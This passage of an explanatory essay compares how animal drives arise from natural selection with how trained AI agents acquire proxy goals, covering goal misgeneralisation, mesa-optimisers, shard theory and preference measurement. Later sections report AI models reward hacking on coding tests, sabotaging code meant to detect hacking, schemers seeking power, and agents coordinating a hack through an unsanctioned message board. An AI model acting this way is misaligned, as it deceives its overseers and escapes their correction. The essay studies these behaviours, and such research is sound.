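In those systems, people or language models usually chose the categories, but nobody chose them for animals. Natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, which looks like a single objective, yet it produced animals with hunger, thirst, pain and attachment. People often cite this precedent to argue that an agent with one external reward could develop several drives.

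Vamplew and colleagues point out that mammals find sex and contact with offspring rewarding in themselves, but not reproduction. An animal that seeks both sex and contact with its offspring will tend to have descendants without needing a goal of having them. Hamidi and Deacon make a similar distinction for a simple bacterium. Replication happens across generations, while within its lifetime the cell moves along chemical gradients and regulates its temperature, acidity and water balance. A cell can do this with chemical feedback alone, so having several concerns doesn't require several reward signals. The useful evidence therefore comes from animals in which researchers can trace a link from a bodily need to learning.

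### How selection produces an appetite for salt

Suppose a population of mice lives where salt is scarce, and a mutation makes salt taste better to a mouse that is short of sodium. Mice with the mutation survive more often, so the gene spreads over many generations. A mouse born later inherits this reward signal and uses it to learn which rock is salty and how to get there. Its young inherit the appetite but have to find the rock themselves.

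Selection plays the same part here as the outer loop in the searches for an internal reward. Real salt appetite is as direct as this invented one. Rats that lack sodium drink salty water eagerly the first time they find it, before they could have learned that it helps.

Vamplew and colleagues list three kinds of sensor that affect how much an animal values salt at a given moment: taste receptors, internal sensors that respond to swallowed food, and detectors of blood osmolality, which is the concentration of dissolved particles in the blood. They count these as several objectives for a single nutrient. But all three serve one lasting concern, so it seems better to call them three measurements for one drive. The osmolality detectors also serve a second drive, thirst, because blood becomes more concentrated when an animal has either too much salt or too little water. So we can't work out how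 many drives an animal has by counting its sensors.

An animal needs several sensors because they differ in speed and reliability, as an experiment on thirsty mice shows. In *Dopamine subsystems that track internal states*, Grove, Gray and colleagues (2022) recorded neurons in the ventral tegmental area, a part of the midbrain. These neurons release dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in learning from rewards. The researchers filmed the cells through a tiny implanted lens, using a fluorescent protein that brightens when a cell is active. After a night without water, the mice drank for five minutes, and 22% of the dopamine neurons became active while the mice licked. A second wave of activity, involving 39% of the neurons, began about ten minutes after the first sip, when the bottle was already gone.

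Grove and colleagues then changed the drink, and in some tests pumped it straight into the stomach.

| What the mice received | Response during drinking | Later response |
|---|---|---|
| Water to drink | Brief activation | Activation |
| Concentrated salt water to drink | Brief activation | No delayed activation |
| Water pumped into the stomach | (no drinking) | Activation |
| Concentrated salt water pumped into the stomach | (no drinking) | Net inhibition |

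Mice will drink the salt solution the first time they encounter it, although it dehydrates them. The neurons responded during licking whether or not the drink hydrated the mice, and only their later response depended on whether it did. An injection of mannitol, which contains no sodium, inhibited the neurons about as much as an equally concentrated salt injection. The neurons were therefore responding to the concentration of the blood rather than to sodium itself, so the experiment is more about water balance than the appetite for salt.

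The later signal also affected learning. When the researchers separated a fluid's taste from its effect on the body, mice quickly learned to prefer one fluid to another solely because it rehydrated them better. They didn't learn this preference if the researchers silenced the dopamine neurons after the mice drank.

Weber, Yee and colleagues (2025), in *The interoceptive origin of reinforcement learning*, argue that bodily signals of this kind, which arise after swallowing and outside awareness, are the primary rewards for food and drink. They treat earlier signals, such as taste, as proxies that help an animal learn and plan. This makes Vamplew and colleagues' example of a taste sensor less clear-cut, because some of a taste's attraction may be an ordinary learned value. The thirsty mice certainly learned such a value for a fluid, through a reward signal they were born with, and didn't acquire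 a new drive.

Vamplew and colleagues also mention human concerns that look less innate. These include moral preferences for equality or authority, and ten broad values, such as security and benevolence, that Schwartz and colleagues identified across cultures. If people acquired any of these as new reward signals during their lives, that would be a closer parallel to an agent that makes its own drives. But people can hold distinct values without a separate reward signal for each, and the studies of values weren't designed to test whether such signals exist.

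### Separate pathways from the body

To compare hunger with thirst, Grove and colleagues pumped a liquid food into the stomachs of mice. About 10% of the dopamine neurons became active during the infusion and 13% afterwards. How strongly a neuron responded to food didn't predict how strongly it responded to water at the same stage, so the two needs affected largely different cells.

Hunger is also divided. *Learning of food preferences* describes separate sensors for sugar and fat in the gut. Sugar binds to a transporter called SGLT1, while fatty acids act partly on two receptors, GPR40 and GPR120. Signals from both reach dopamine circuits in the brain, largely through the vagus nerve. PsyPost's *Neuroscientists identify new gut brain circuits linked to sugar and fat cravings* describes an experiment in which researchers eliminated the neurons that respond to fat. This weakened the animals'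 preference for flavours associated with fat, but not for those associated with sugar. Eliminating the neurons that respond to sugar weakened only the preference for flavours associated with sugar.

This result is better evidence of separate components than any recording, because it shows that one preference can disappear while the other survives. It is like setting the forager's heat component to zero and checking that the forager still seeks food.

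The effects of the two pathways also seem to combine. *Separate gut-brain circuits for fat and sugar reinforcement combine to promote overeating* (2024), from the French agricultural research institute INRAE, describes the pathways as separate and potentially additive. *Rethinking Appetite* reports that mice drank nearly twice as much of a mixture of fat and sugar as of either nutrient alone, although the drinks had equal calories. The mixture also triggered more dopamine release. If the reward depended only on calories, the three drinks should have been equally attractive. The result fits a reward with two components that the brain adds together, at least roughly.

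### Two needs in the same neurons

Once food and water are inside the body, separate cells track them, but most dopamine neurons respond to signs of both. *Need-selective gating of dopamine neuron cue responses by real and virtual hunger* (Mamaligas, Berke and colleagues, 2025), a preprint from the same group of laboratories, describes mice trained with two tones, one meaning that food was available at one port and the other that water was available at a second port. Hungry mice completed 68% of the food trials and 29% of the water trials, while thirsty mice completed 28% of the food trials and 70% of the water trials.

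The table gives the dopamine neurons' combined response to each tone, in standard deviations, and the share of individual neurons that responded to both.

| State of the mice | Food tone | Water tone | Neurons that responded to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | 7.6 | 4.6 | 72% of 84 |
| Thirsty | 4.4 | 8.4 | 62% of 69 |

Neurons that responded strongly to one tone also tended to respond strongly to the other. The researchers then stimulated AgRP neurons, hypothalamic cells that promote hunger, in mice that had eaten and drunk as much as they wanted. This increased the dopamine response to the food tone and left the response to the water tone unchanged.

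Hunger and thirst are separate needs, but they act on largely the same neurons by changing how strongly those neurons respond to each tone. The researchers couldn't reliably track individual neurons from one day to the next, so they don't know whether a neuron that favours food when the mouse is hungry favours water when the mouse is thirsty.

The balance can shift completely when something more important comes along. The Transmitter's *Reconstructing dopamine's link to reward* describes an experiment on male songbirds, whose dopamine neurons normally respond to water and to errors in their own singing. When a potential mate answered a male's song, his neurons stopped responding to water and singing errors and responded to her call instead.

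### Varied responses to one reward

According to the standard theory, dopamine neurons signal a reward prediction error, which is the difference between the reward an animal expected and what it got. If V is the expected value before a step and V′ is the expected value after it, the error is

δ = r + γV′ − V

In a classic 1997 experiment, monkeys received juice after a light came on. At first, their dopamine neurons responded to the juice. After training, the neurons responded to the light, and their activity dipped if no juice followed. The response looked like a single signal shared by the whole population, and *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity* still describes it as rather stereotyped from one neuron to the next.

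Dopamine neurons have shown much more varied responses in more complex experiments. Ben Engelhard, Ilana Witten and their colleagues recorded these neurons in mice running through a virtual T-shaped maze. Small towers appeared on both sides, and the mice earned water by turning towards the side with more towers. Among 303 neurons from 20 mice, some responded to towers on one side, and others to the mouse's position or the direction it was facing. When the water arrived, however, the neurons responded much like one another.

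Hamidi and Deacon cite this group's later work as a challenge to the idea of a scalar reward. But the model that Nathaniel Daw, Witten and colleagues developed to explain the recordings has only one reward. The animal predicts that reward from many features of its situation, such as the latest tower or its position in the maze, and each neuron covers only some of them. In the simplest version, with N neurons and one feature for each, the error that neuron i reports is

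δᵢ = r/N + wᵢ·(γφᵢ′ − φᵢ)

where φᵢ is the feature before the step, φᵢ′ is the feature after it, and wᵢ is its weight in the prediction.

In an example with two neurons and γ set to 1, neuron A covers towers, with a weight of 0.4, and neuron B covers position. When a tower appears, A's feature goes from 0 to 1, so A signals an error of 0.4 and B signals 0. The errors sum to 0.4, as the standard theory predicts. When the mouse gets water worth 1, the reward itself adds 0.5 to each neuron's error. A and B respond differently in the maze and similarly to the water, as real neurons did. But the mouse in this model wants only water, and the two neurons use different features to predict it.

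To test the model, the researchers compared responses to towers that extended the lead of the side with more towers so far and towers that reduced it. A tower that extends the lead makes a correct choice more likely, so it should produce a larger prediction error. The neurons that responded preferentially to towers responded more strongly when a tower extended the lead, which suggests that they encoded part of a prediction error and not simply the sight of a tower.

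Neurons can also differ in how optimistic their predictions are. *Advanced Reinforcement Learning and Its Connections with Brain Neuroscience* describes recordings from mice in which the same reward produced a positive error in some dopamine neurons and a negative error in others. If one neuron's prediction is 3 drops of juice and another's is 7, then 5 drops give errors of +2 and −2, though both errors still concern the same juice.

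In *Dopaminergic responses to identity prediction errors depend differently on the orbitofrontal cortex*, Takahashi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that rats' dopamine neurons fired more when the flavour of a reward changed, as well as when its amount increased. The dopamine signal therefore carries more than an overall value. But a signal about the kind of reward is not enough for a separate drive, because a rat can notice a change of flavour without having a lasting concern for either flavour.

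A shared error signal wouldn't show that an animal has only one objective, either. Imagine that an animal's reward is

r = hunger × food + thirst × water

and that it learns everything from the error in this one number. With hunger at 0.9 and thirst at 0.1, a unit of food is worth 0.9 and a unit of water 0.1. If the levels of need swap, so do the rewards. Damage to the animal's water sensor would remove one concern and leave the other, although the error signal was a single number throughout. Vamplew and colleagues make this point about dopamine, which they describe as driving learning across many domains.

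Researchers disagree about the prediction-error theory of dopamine. Gershman, Assad and colleagues defend a broader version of it in *Explaining Dopamine through Prediction Errors and Beyond* (2024). Vijay Namboodiri and colleagues propose instead that dopamine prompts an animal to look back for the cause of something meaningful. The Transmitter reports that their model predicted dopamine release better than the classic theory in 11 experiments. Joe Paton replies that other versions of the prediction-error model can explain most of the same data. Neither account implies a particular number of drives.

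### Whether the brain has a common currency

A hungry, thirsty animal has to choose between food and water, so its brain may value both on a single scale. Some learning experiments support this. If an animal has learned to expect food after a tone, and researchers then add a light to the tone and replace the food with water, the animal may learn little about the light. It seems to treat the water as a substitute for the food.

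Vamplew and colleagues accept that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area at the front of the brain, might represent something like a common currency. But food has a higher value there when an animal is hungry, and drinking when it is thirsty, so they argue that the exchange rate keeps changing and that no single objective can explain this. Their conclusion is too strong, because the drive-reduction formula produces changing exchange rates from one reward number, provided the state includes the body's condition.

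They also argue that no single reward signal could combine pain and hunger, because pain calls for an immediate response whereas an animal can put off eating for hours or days. But a single signal could do this by penalising an injury heavily at once and hunger only lightly until the animal's reserves run low. A more serious problem would arise if the brain discounted food and pain at different rates, because their separate values would then no longer add up to the value of a single reward.

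Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv challenged the common currency in a different way in 2021, arguing that the brain may not compute economic values at all. A neuron whose activity rises with an option's value may be responding to something else that varies with value, and an animal could learn directly what to do in each situation without first assigning a value to each option. Joshua Dudman and Luke Coddington's work on mice gives this idea some support. They found that a model that adjusts behaviour directly was a closer match to how individual mice learned a task than the standard model, which learns values first.

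Hayden and Niv's dispute with the common-currency view is about how the brain chooses between drives, and it leaves open how many drives there are. If they are right, the brain does not add hunger to thirst, but the animal would still eat when hungry and drink when thirsty. If they are wrong, the common currency could still be a sum of several drives.

### An objective that the animal never receives

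There is therefore fairly good evidence that hunger and thirst are separable drives, but they arose differently from how an artificial agent learns. They came from genetic changes selected over many generations, and selection never gives an animal a reward to learn from. Those changes also built the taste receptors and gut sensors that the drives depend on, whereas an ordinary learning algorithm can't grow a new sensor. This is evidence that an outer loop such as selection can produce several internal rewards from one criterion, fitness, but not that a learner can do so during its own training.

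Hamidi and Deacon suggest a way to narrow this gap. Under a family of theories called Darwinian neurodynamics, patterns of brain activity copy themselves with variations, and the more successful patterns spread to neighbouring groups of neurons. In one simulation, the patterns represented solutions to a combinatorial problem. Hamidi and Deacon propose that such patterns could also represent reward functions, which might let a brain search for better ones within a single lifetime. They describe their argument as largely conceptual, and the simulation didn't evolve any reward functions.

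An artificial agent may receive its external reward at every step. This provides far more information than an animal's number of descendants provides for natural selection, so the components of the agent's reward should be easier to find. But an animal needs internal rewards partly because reproductive success comes much too late to teach it what to eat, and an agent with frequent rewards has less need of internal substitutes. The animal precedent therefore seems most relevant to agents whose reward is rare or delayed, as in Capture the Flag, where selection based on match results shaped how much agents valued events in the game.

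Natural selection also has no intentions, so hunger and thirst evolved without a designer's objectives to match. They therefore can't show that an agent's drives would match its designer's objectives. They may still give some reason for hope, because they reflect a real division in the world, where a body can run out of energy and water independently. An agent might likewise develop drives that match its designer's objectives if those objectives depend on things that vary independently, such as the states of a robot's battery and its parcel. There is less reason to expect a good match for objectives that nearly always rise and fall together.

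### Drives in a changed world

People who use contraception can satisfy their desires for sex and attachment while having few children or none. Their drives work much as before but are less closely tied to reproduction. Effective contraception has been widespread for only a few generations, so natural selection has had little time to change them.

Food is the other common example. *Burgers, brains, and evolution* attributes human cravings for fat and sugar to a past when energy-rich foods were rare and helped people survive. Today, those cravings encourage many people to overeat. *Fat and Carbohydrate Interact to Potentiate Food Reward in Healthy Weight* notes that artificial sweeteners even provide a sweet taste without the energy that used to come with it.

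More than one sensor gives some protection against this. *Gut–brain circuits for fat preference* reports that mice without sweet taste receptors still develop a strong preference for sugar, because the gut detects it too. Sweeteners don't create that preference because they don't activate the gut's sugar circuit. But this check fails when someone eats too much real sugar, because it satisfies both the tongue and the gut, and the harm may take years to appear.

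Other researchers question whether cravings are to blame. *In defense of pleasure* (Sung and Small, 2025) argues that the pleasure of eating doesn't cause the obesity epidemic, and that a regular unhealthy diet makes people less sensitive to the bodily signals that determine how rewarding food is. On that view, the new environment damages the signals the drive depends on, whereas on the usual view the drive works as it always did and causes harm because food is plentiful. Obesity is also a less direct example than contraception, since poor health doesn't necessarily mean fewer descendants.

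A designer can respond to such a mismatch much faster than natural selection can. If a robot keeps seeking something that no longer helps, its designer can change the reward and retrain it within days. This weakens the analogy with animals for closely supervised agents, but much less for an agent that keeps working after training ends. That agent's drives may stay the same while its surroundings change, and the designer can't correct a mismatch that nobody has noticed.

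## What trained networks turn out to pursue

A trained network is easier to study than an animal whose environment has changed, because experimenters know the network's external reward exactly and can rearrange its surroundings. The networks described here have no module that computes an internal reward. Any drives they have were formed in the same connection strengths that produce their actions, like the imagined forager's aversion to everything red. Researchers must infer these drives from what the network does in new situations or from its internal activity.

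### An agent that runs past its coin

In the video game CoinRun, the player starts at the left of a level and dodges enemies and obstacles to collect a coin, which gives the only reward, worth 10. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When they moved the coin to random places, the agents still dodged the obstacles expertly but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

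This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. The designer's reward was correct throughout, but the training levels fitted "get the coin" and "go right" equally well, much as the delivery robot's collisions fitted two explanations.

Placing the coin at random in just 2% of CoinRun's training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level learned to find them anywhere. In a maze game, by contrast, agents that had learned to find cheese in the top-right corner kept favouring that corner unless the cheese could appear over quite a large area during training. In both games, the experimenters already knew which two goals they had to separate.

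In another experiment, agents learned to reach a yellow line in a maze and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. They chose the gem 89% of the time, so they had generalised by colour instead of shape.

In the other experiment, agents earned a reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys. When Langosco and colleagues put the agents in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agents went out of their way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless. Some even tried to reach the keys in their own inventory, which the game displays in a corner of the screen. Ordinary training was enough to give keys a value of their own here, whereas the earlier search for internal rewards needed an outer loop to do so.

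Each of these agents had two parts, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates future reward. In CoinRun, the critic gave high values to the end of the level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. Langosco and colleagues then made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the actor went through the wall all 114 times it got there. The same reward had trained the critic to value reaching the wall and the actor to go right, so inferring the agent's goal from its critic would have led to a wrong prediction of its behaviour.

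### Why a learned planner might have proxy goals

Two years before these experiments, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, had set out why training on one objective might produce a system with another. They were concerned with networks that learn to plan, meaning that the network itself searches through possible actions for those that score well on some objective it represents internally. They call such a network a mesa-optimiser and its objective a mesa-objective. In outline, training then involves two searches:

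network's policy = the policy that scores highest on the network's own objective

training's choice = the network whose policy earns the most external reward

Training scores only the policy, not the objective that produced it, so a network can score well with any objective that leads to the right behaviour in training.

Richer data cannot always determine which objective a network learns. Suppose pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, nothing else turns it on, and the external reward is for light. A network that pursues light and one that pursues button presses will behave identically. The reward arrives when the lamp turns on rather than when the button is pressed, so the data identify light as the right objective. But both networks earn the same reward, so training need not favor the one that pursues light.

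Hubinger and colleagues also give a reason for training to favour proxies, which are goals that usually go along with the external reward. A network that pursued only the external reward would have to work out, in each situation, how its options affected that reward. Training can do some of this work in advance by giving the network proxies to pursue directly. In their example, a child who cares only about spreading its genes has to reason that stubbing a toe would slightly lower its chances of reproducing twenty years later, while a child who dislikes pain can avoid stubbing it without that calculation.

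Proxies can save an agent work, which is probably the best theoretical reason to expect several drives from one reward. A complicated environment offers more proxies and makes the work they save more valuable. The idea also agrees with the finding by Sorg, Singh and Lewis that internal rewards helped agents with a limited ability to plan. But pursuing a proxy can stop serving the goal it stood for. A cleaning robot that values sweeping dusty floors will do well in training, but may later scatter the dust so that it can sweep again.

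The argument assumes that the network plans, but most trained networks may not. Hubinger and colleagues regard the conditions that produce learned planners as poorly understood. Langosco and colleagues say that their agents' behaviour doesn't show that the agents plan, since an agent can misgeneralise without any internal search.

### Reward as a trainer

Alex Turner made a different argument in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), an essay about what reward does to a network mechanically. His main subject was policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly. In their simplest form, after the agent has taken an action,

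change in θ = step size × reward × slope of the action's log-probability

where θ stands for the network's adjustable numbers. Take the agent from the meta-gradient example, which chooses action A with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−θ)). At θ = 0 that probability is 0.5 and the slope for A is also 0.5. If the agent tries A and receives 1, a step of size 1 raises θ to 0.5 and the probability of A to 0.62. A reward of 2 would have raised θ to 1 and the probability to 0.73.

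The reward determines how much the network's parameters, θ, change, and is not used after that. The agent never observes it unless someone feeds it back as an input. Turner concludes that reward strengthens the computations that led to it, which usually concern the task. A robot rewarded for putting rubbish in a bin becomes better at noticing rubbish and more inclined to pick it up. If it later discovers the button that delivers its rewards, it has no obvious reason to press it, because training has never strengthened computations about the button.

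He defines a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward, and he doubts that training will typically produce one. He argues that the fact that training selects agents for high reward doesn't show that they will pursue reward. If an agent gets reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training selects for reaching goals and for reaching red things just as strongly as it selects for getting reward.

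The essay's claim is narrower than its title suggests. Turner mainly limits it to agents that learn without planning from a model of their environment, and he expects capable agents to care about reward somewhat, as a secondary value. He also noted that he hadn't analysed language models that start reinforcement learning after training on text. He has since accepted that this matters a good deal, because such models already know what reward is, so training could reinforce thoughts about it from the beginning.

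### Several drives in a maze

Turner and Quintin Pope developed this picture into shard theory, a research programme about how rewards shape values. A shard is a learned influence on decisions that becomes active in certain contexts. In their example, a baby tastes juice and receives an internal reward. The reward strengthens whatever led to the drinking, so the baby later reaches for juice in similar circumstances. Other rewarding experiences produce other shards, for toys or adult company. When several shards are active, they compete to influence the baby's plans.

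Of all these theories, shard theory comes closest to predicting that one reward will produce several drives. Unlike the modules in the designs described earlier, shards don't have to be complete agents with their own learners, and some may be little more than reflexes. But nobody has defined a shard exactly or given a procedure for finding the shards in a given network, so it is hard to say what result would count against the theory.

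*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) reports a partial test on a small network, one of the agents that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese. Turner was a co-author, so this test comes from a proponent. In training, the cheese had always been somewhere in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. When the cheese was placed anywhere in the maze, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the top-right corner.

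The researchers examined about 5,000 mazes that contained a square where the path to the cheese left the path to the corner. A statistical model using three measures of distance predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the network would reach the cheese, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after controlling for the number of steps, which suggests that seeing cheese nearby led the network to pursue it.

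Next, the researchers looked at the activity about halfway through the network, which consists of 128 grids of numbers called channels. In 11 of these, high values marked the position of the cheese. To test whether the network used this information, the researchers replaced the 11 channels with those recorded in another maze. The network's preferred move at the deciding square changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place.

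The researchers could also steer the network directly. When they set one number in one channel to a high value, out of 32,768 numbers at that stage, the network often went to the corresponding part of the maze. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better, and moving the real cheese worked better still, so the network must have had other ways of tracking cheese that they hadn't found.

This is decent evidence that one network, trained on one reward, pursued two goals depending on context. The network seems to have learned both reaching the cheese and reaching the corner because the two coincided closely enough in training that neither displaced the other. These were not two parts of the designer's objective, which was only for the agent to reach the cheese. An agent could therefore end up with more drives than its designer had objectives.

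### The case for pursuing reward itself

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, objected in the comments on Turner's essay. He argued that once a system understands the world well, a policy of choosing whatever it expects to bring reward will tend to outperform one of trying to complete the task. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the network, should therefore favour the first policy over time.

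Suppose a human grader marks 100 answers and makes 5 mistakes, each time preferring a confident wrong answer to a correct one. A model that always answers correctly earns 95 points, while one that predicts the grader's preferences earns 100. Even this small advantage can accumulate over a long training run.

Turner's point about selection still applies, because a model that likes to sound confident when the grader can't judge the answer would also earn 100, without caring about reward. Training on one kind of task may allow many such proxies. But Turner himself raises the consideration that as tasks become more varied, fewer proxies lead to high reward on all of them, while reward is common to every task. If a model trains on both mazes and sonnets, thoughts about reward help in each, while thoughts about cheese help only in the mazes.

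Steve Byrnes, another researcher in the discussion, replied that an agent learns only from what it tries. It may come to want task completion early on, when task and reward still agree, and once it is clever enough to exploit a difference between them, it may deliberately avoid doing so. In the example, it never gives the 5 wrong answers, so training never reinforces them. Other features of training, such as a penalty on complicated solutions, could also outweigh a small difference in reward.

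The disagreement is partly about how often reward and task diverge during training. If they diverge only when the agent seizes control of its reward, the agent can easily avoid discovering the difference. Imperfect human grading constantly produces small differences, and in that kind of training Christiano's side looks stronger. Hubinger and colleagues' argument about saved effort favors the other side, because predicting the grader takes more work than following a good proxy.

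### Three motives with the same score

The behavioural selection model, proposed in 2025, puts these possibilities into one framework. It treats training as a process that selects among cognitive patterns, which are parts of the AI's thinking that can influence its actions. A causal diagram shows how a pattern's actions lead to reward, and how reward leads to the pattern surviving into deployment, when people use the finished system. The model predicts the patterns whose actions do most to cause their own survival. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up by the same author, names three prominent candidates.

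| Pattern | What it wants | What it may do after training |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seeker | Reward, or survival into deployment, for its own sake | Find new ways to obtain what it wants |
| Schemer | Some long-term goal, with survival as a means | Try to gain power over people |
| Kludge | A collection of proxies that paid off in training | Carry on with the proxies, with little skill at wholly new strategies |

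A kludge is the outcome in which a model has several drives. For example, it might have one proxy for agreeing with the user and another for making software tests pass. In the ideal case, all three patterns behave identically in training, since each does whatever training selects for most strongly. They therefore get the same score, and predicting which one a developer will get requires a further assumption about which patterns arise easily.

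The model also leaves a lot out, as its author acknowledges. An AI might change its motives by reflecting on them, and the follow-up suggests this could be the dominant influence. Motives might also spread among AI systems after training, somewhat as culture spreads among people. The model is therefore more useful for listing the motives a given training process could produce than for forecasting the values of a system that keeps learning.

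### Cheating, and what a sentence can change

Current language models exploit mistakes in their scoring, which researchers call reward hacking. A model asked to write a program might write code that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers. A fitness-seeker, a schemer or a kludge could each behave this way, although the name "reward hacking" suggests that the model wants reward.

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a study of what else a model learns when it learns to cheat. They gave a model information about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks from Anthropic's production training that they knew were vulnerable to such cheating. One trick was to end the program early so that the tests appeared to have passed.

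When the model learned to cheat, its scores on tests of wider misbehaviour rose sharply, although nothing in the training had rewarded that misbehaviour. When asked to work on code for detecting reward hacking, the model tried to sabotage the work in 12% of cases. Standard safety training on chat-like prompts made it behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved in some tasks where it acted on its own.

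The researchers then changed only the description of the task, telling the model in its training prompt that reward hacking was acceptable. The model still cheated in nearly every case, and the reward was much the same as before, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75–90%.

A plausible explanation is that the model had learned from text that people who break rules in one respect tend to break them in others. Rewarding forbidden cheating would then have strengthened that whole character, whereas permitted cheating implied nothing about character. This supports Turner's claim that you can't infer a network's motives from its reward function. It is weaker evidence that the model acquired a lasting drive to cheat or sabotage, since the tests measured how often it misbehaved in particular set-ups. The researchers also chose tasks with known flaws and told the model about the tricks, so the 12%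 isn't an estimate for ordinary training.

Outside researchers have also begun to examine real incidents. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three of them spent six days at OpenAI studying agents that had used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

### One utility or several

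Another line of research asks language models what they prefer and checks whether the answers fit together. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and presented them in pairs to 23 models. Each model had to choose the event it would prefer. The researchers asked every question with the options in both orders, combined the answers, and fitted a utility to each event, which is a number for how much the model favours it. Because answers vary, each utility is a bell curve with a mean μ and a variance σ², and

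probability of choosing x over y = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. If x has a mean of 1, y has a mean of 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x with probability Φ(1), or 84% of the time.

The larger the model, the better a single set of utilities predicted its choices. Cycles, where a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, made up less than 1% of sampled triples in the largest models. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire at a certain museum. The largest models named the option with their highest utility more than 60% of the time, well above chance when there are many paintings to choose from.

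An agent can have a coherent utility whether it has one drive or twenty with fixed weights, so coherence doesn't show that these models have only one. The forager at the junction combines separate food and heat values into totals of 6.0 and 7.29, and any agent that ranks its options by such totals will choose consistently.

Inconsistent choices can show that a model uses more than one ranking, but they too leave the number of drives uncertain. A model that uses three rankings equally often (A over B over C, B over C over A, and C over A over B) will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A two thirds of the time each. These choices form a cycle even though each ranking is consistent. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reports such cycles across models and subjects, in patterns that no single ranking can explain. It also reports that mixtures of several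 rankings often predicted new choices better than a single ranking did.

Yet *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) found that a single ranking predicted 94.4% of new choices on average, for seven recent models and four subjects (religions, animals, countries and policies). These results may be compatible, since a mixture of rankings can explain some of the choices that a single ranking gets wrong. The rankings in a mixture also needn't be drives, because a model might answer some questions in one role and some in another.

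Critics also object that a model's choices can change with the wording of the question. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) tests for this by, for example, describing the same medical programme in terms of people saved or people lost. Mazeika and colleagues averaged results across the different orders of the options, but this can hide the effect of order. If a model always picks whichever of x and y comes first, it will choose each half the time, and the method will record it as indifferent between them. The rest of its answers could still produce a sensible ranking, even if the order of the options decided many of its choices.

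A model's stated preferences may also be a poor guide to what it does. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) gave models decisions with uncertain outcomes and inferred their preferences from the actions they chose. The inferred preferences described the models' later actions substantially better than the stated ones did.

These utilities may also be weak evidence about the effects of reward. Mazeika and colleagues found that models' utilities become more similar as the models get larger, and they suspect that overlapping training text is the reason. If so, much of what they measured may have formed before any reinforcement learning began. To show that a reward produced a preference, researchers would have to measure the same model before and after training on that reward, and compare it with a copy trained on a different one.

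### Telling a drive from a habit

An agent with a habit repeats what worked in familiar conditions, while an agent with a drive will find a new way to the same result. Langosco and colleagues turned this distinction into a calculation for a small grid. They compared how probable an agent's path would be if it were heading for some square, averaged over the possible squares, with how probable it would be under a fixed movement rule with no goal.

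When experimenters moved the goal, one agent went efficiently to the old location, and the calculation gave a probability of more than 99.9% that it was pursuing a goal, though the wrong one. A second agent, which had only memorised a route, got stuck when they moved the starting point, and its probability was about 7%. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger worlds, but experimenters can still test for a goal by blocking the agent's usual route and seeing whether it takes a detour.

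Psychologists use a related test on rats that have learned to press a lever for food. They make the food unappealing, for instance by feeding the rat until it is full, and then give it access to the lever again. A rat that keeps pressing at the same rate is acting from habit. A rough equivalent for a language model that cheats on software tests would be to tell it that nobody will run the tests. If the model cheated to get a good score, it should stop, and if it cheats anyway, the cheating is more likely to be a habit. The test only works if the model believes this claim.

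Behavioural tests like these can rule out some motives. The test with a permeable wall, for example, showed that the CoinRun actor's goal was not to reach the wall. But these tests can't distinguish between motives that would lead to the same action in every available test, and a scheming model that recognised a test would have reason to act like a model with harmless motives.

Evidence from inside the network can help with that, and it is stronger when researchers intervene on the network. Mazeika and colleagues trained linear probes, simple formulas that predict a model's utilities from its internal activity. The probes worked better on larger models, so the information is present, but the models might not use it to make choices. Replacing the cheese channels was a stronger test because it changed what the maze network did. Even there, the researchers had to find the channels by eye, in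 a network with 3.5 million adjustable numbers whose goal was visible on the screen.

For current systems, a comment under *From personas to intentions* suggests combining evidence from a model's behaviour, explanations and internal activity to reconstruct its working principles. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes a call for companies to investigate which motives were behind serious incidents and how training produced those motives.

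To show that a network has several drives, experimenters would need something like the study in which mice stopped liking flavours associated with fat but still liked those associated with sugar. They would suppress the activity that seems to produce one drive, then check that the network stopped pursuing that drive's goal by both familiar and unfamiliar routes, while its other pursuits continued. If the network lost only one familiar response and still reached the same result another way, they would have found a habit but not the drive behind it.
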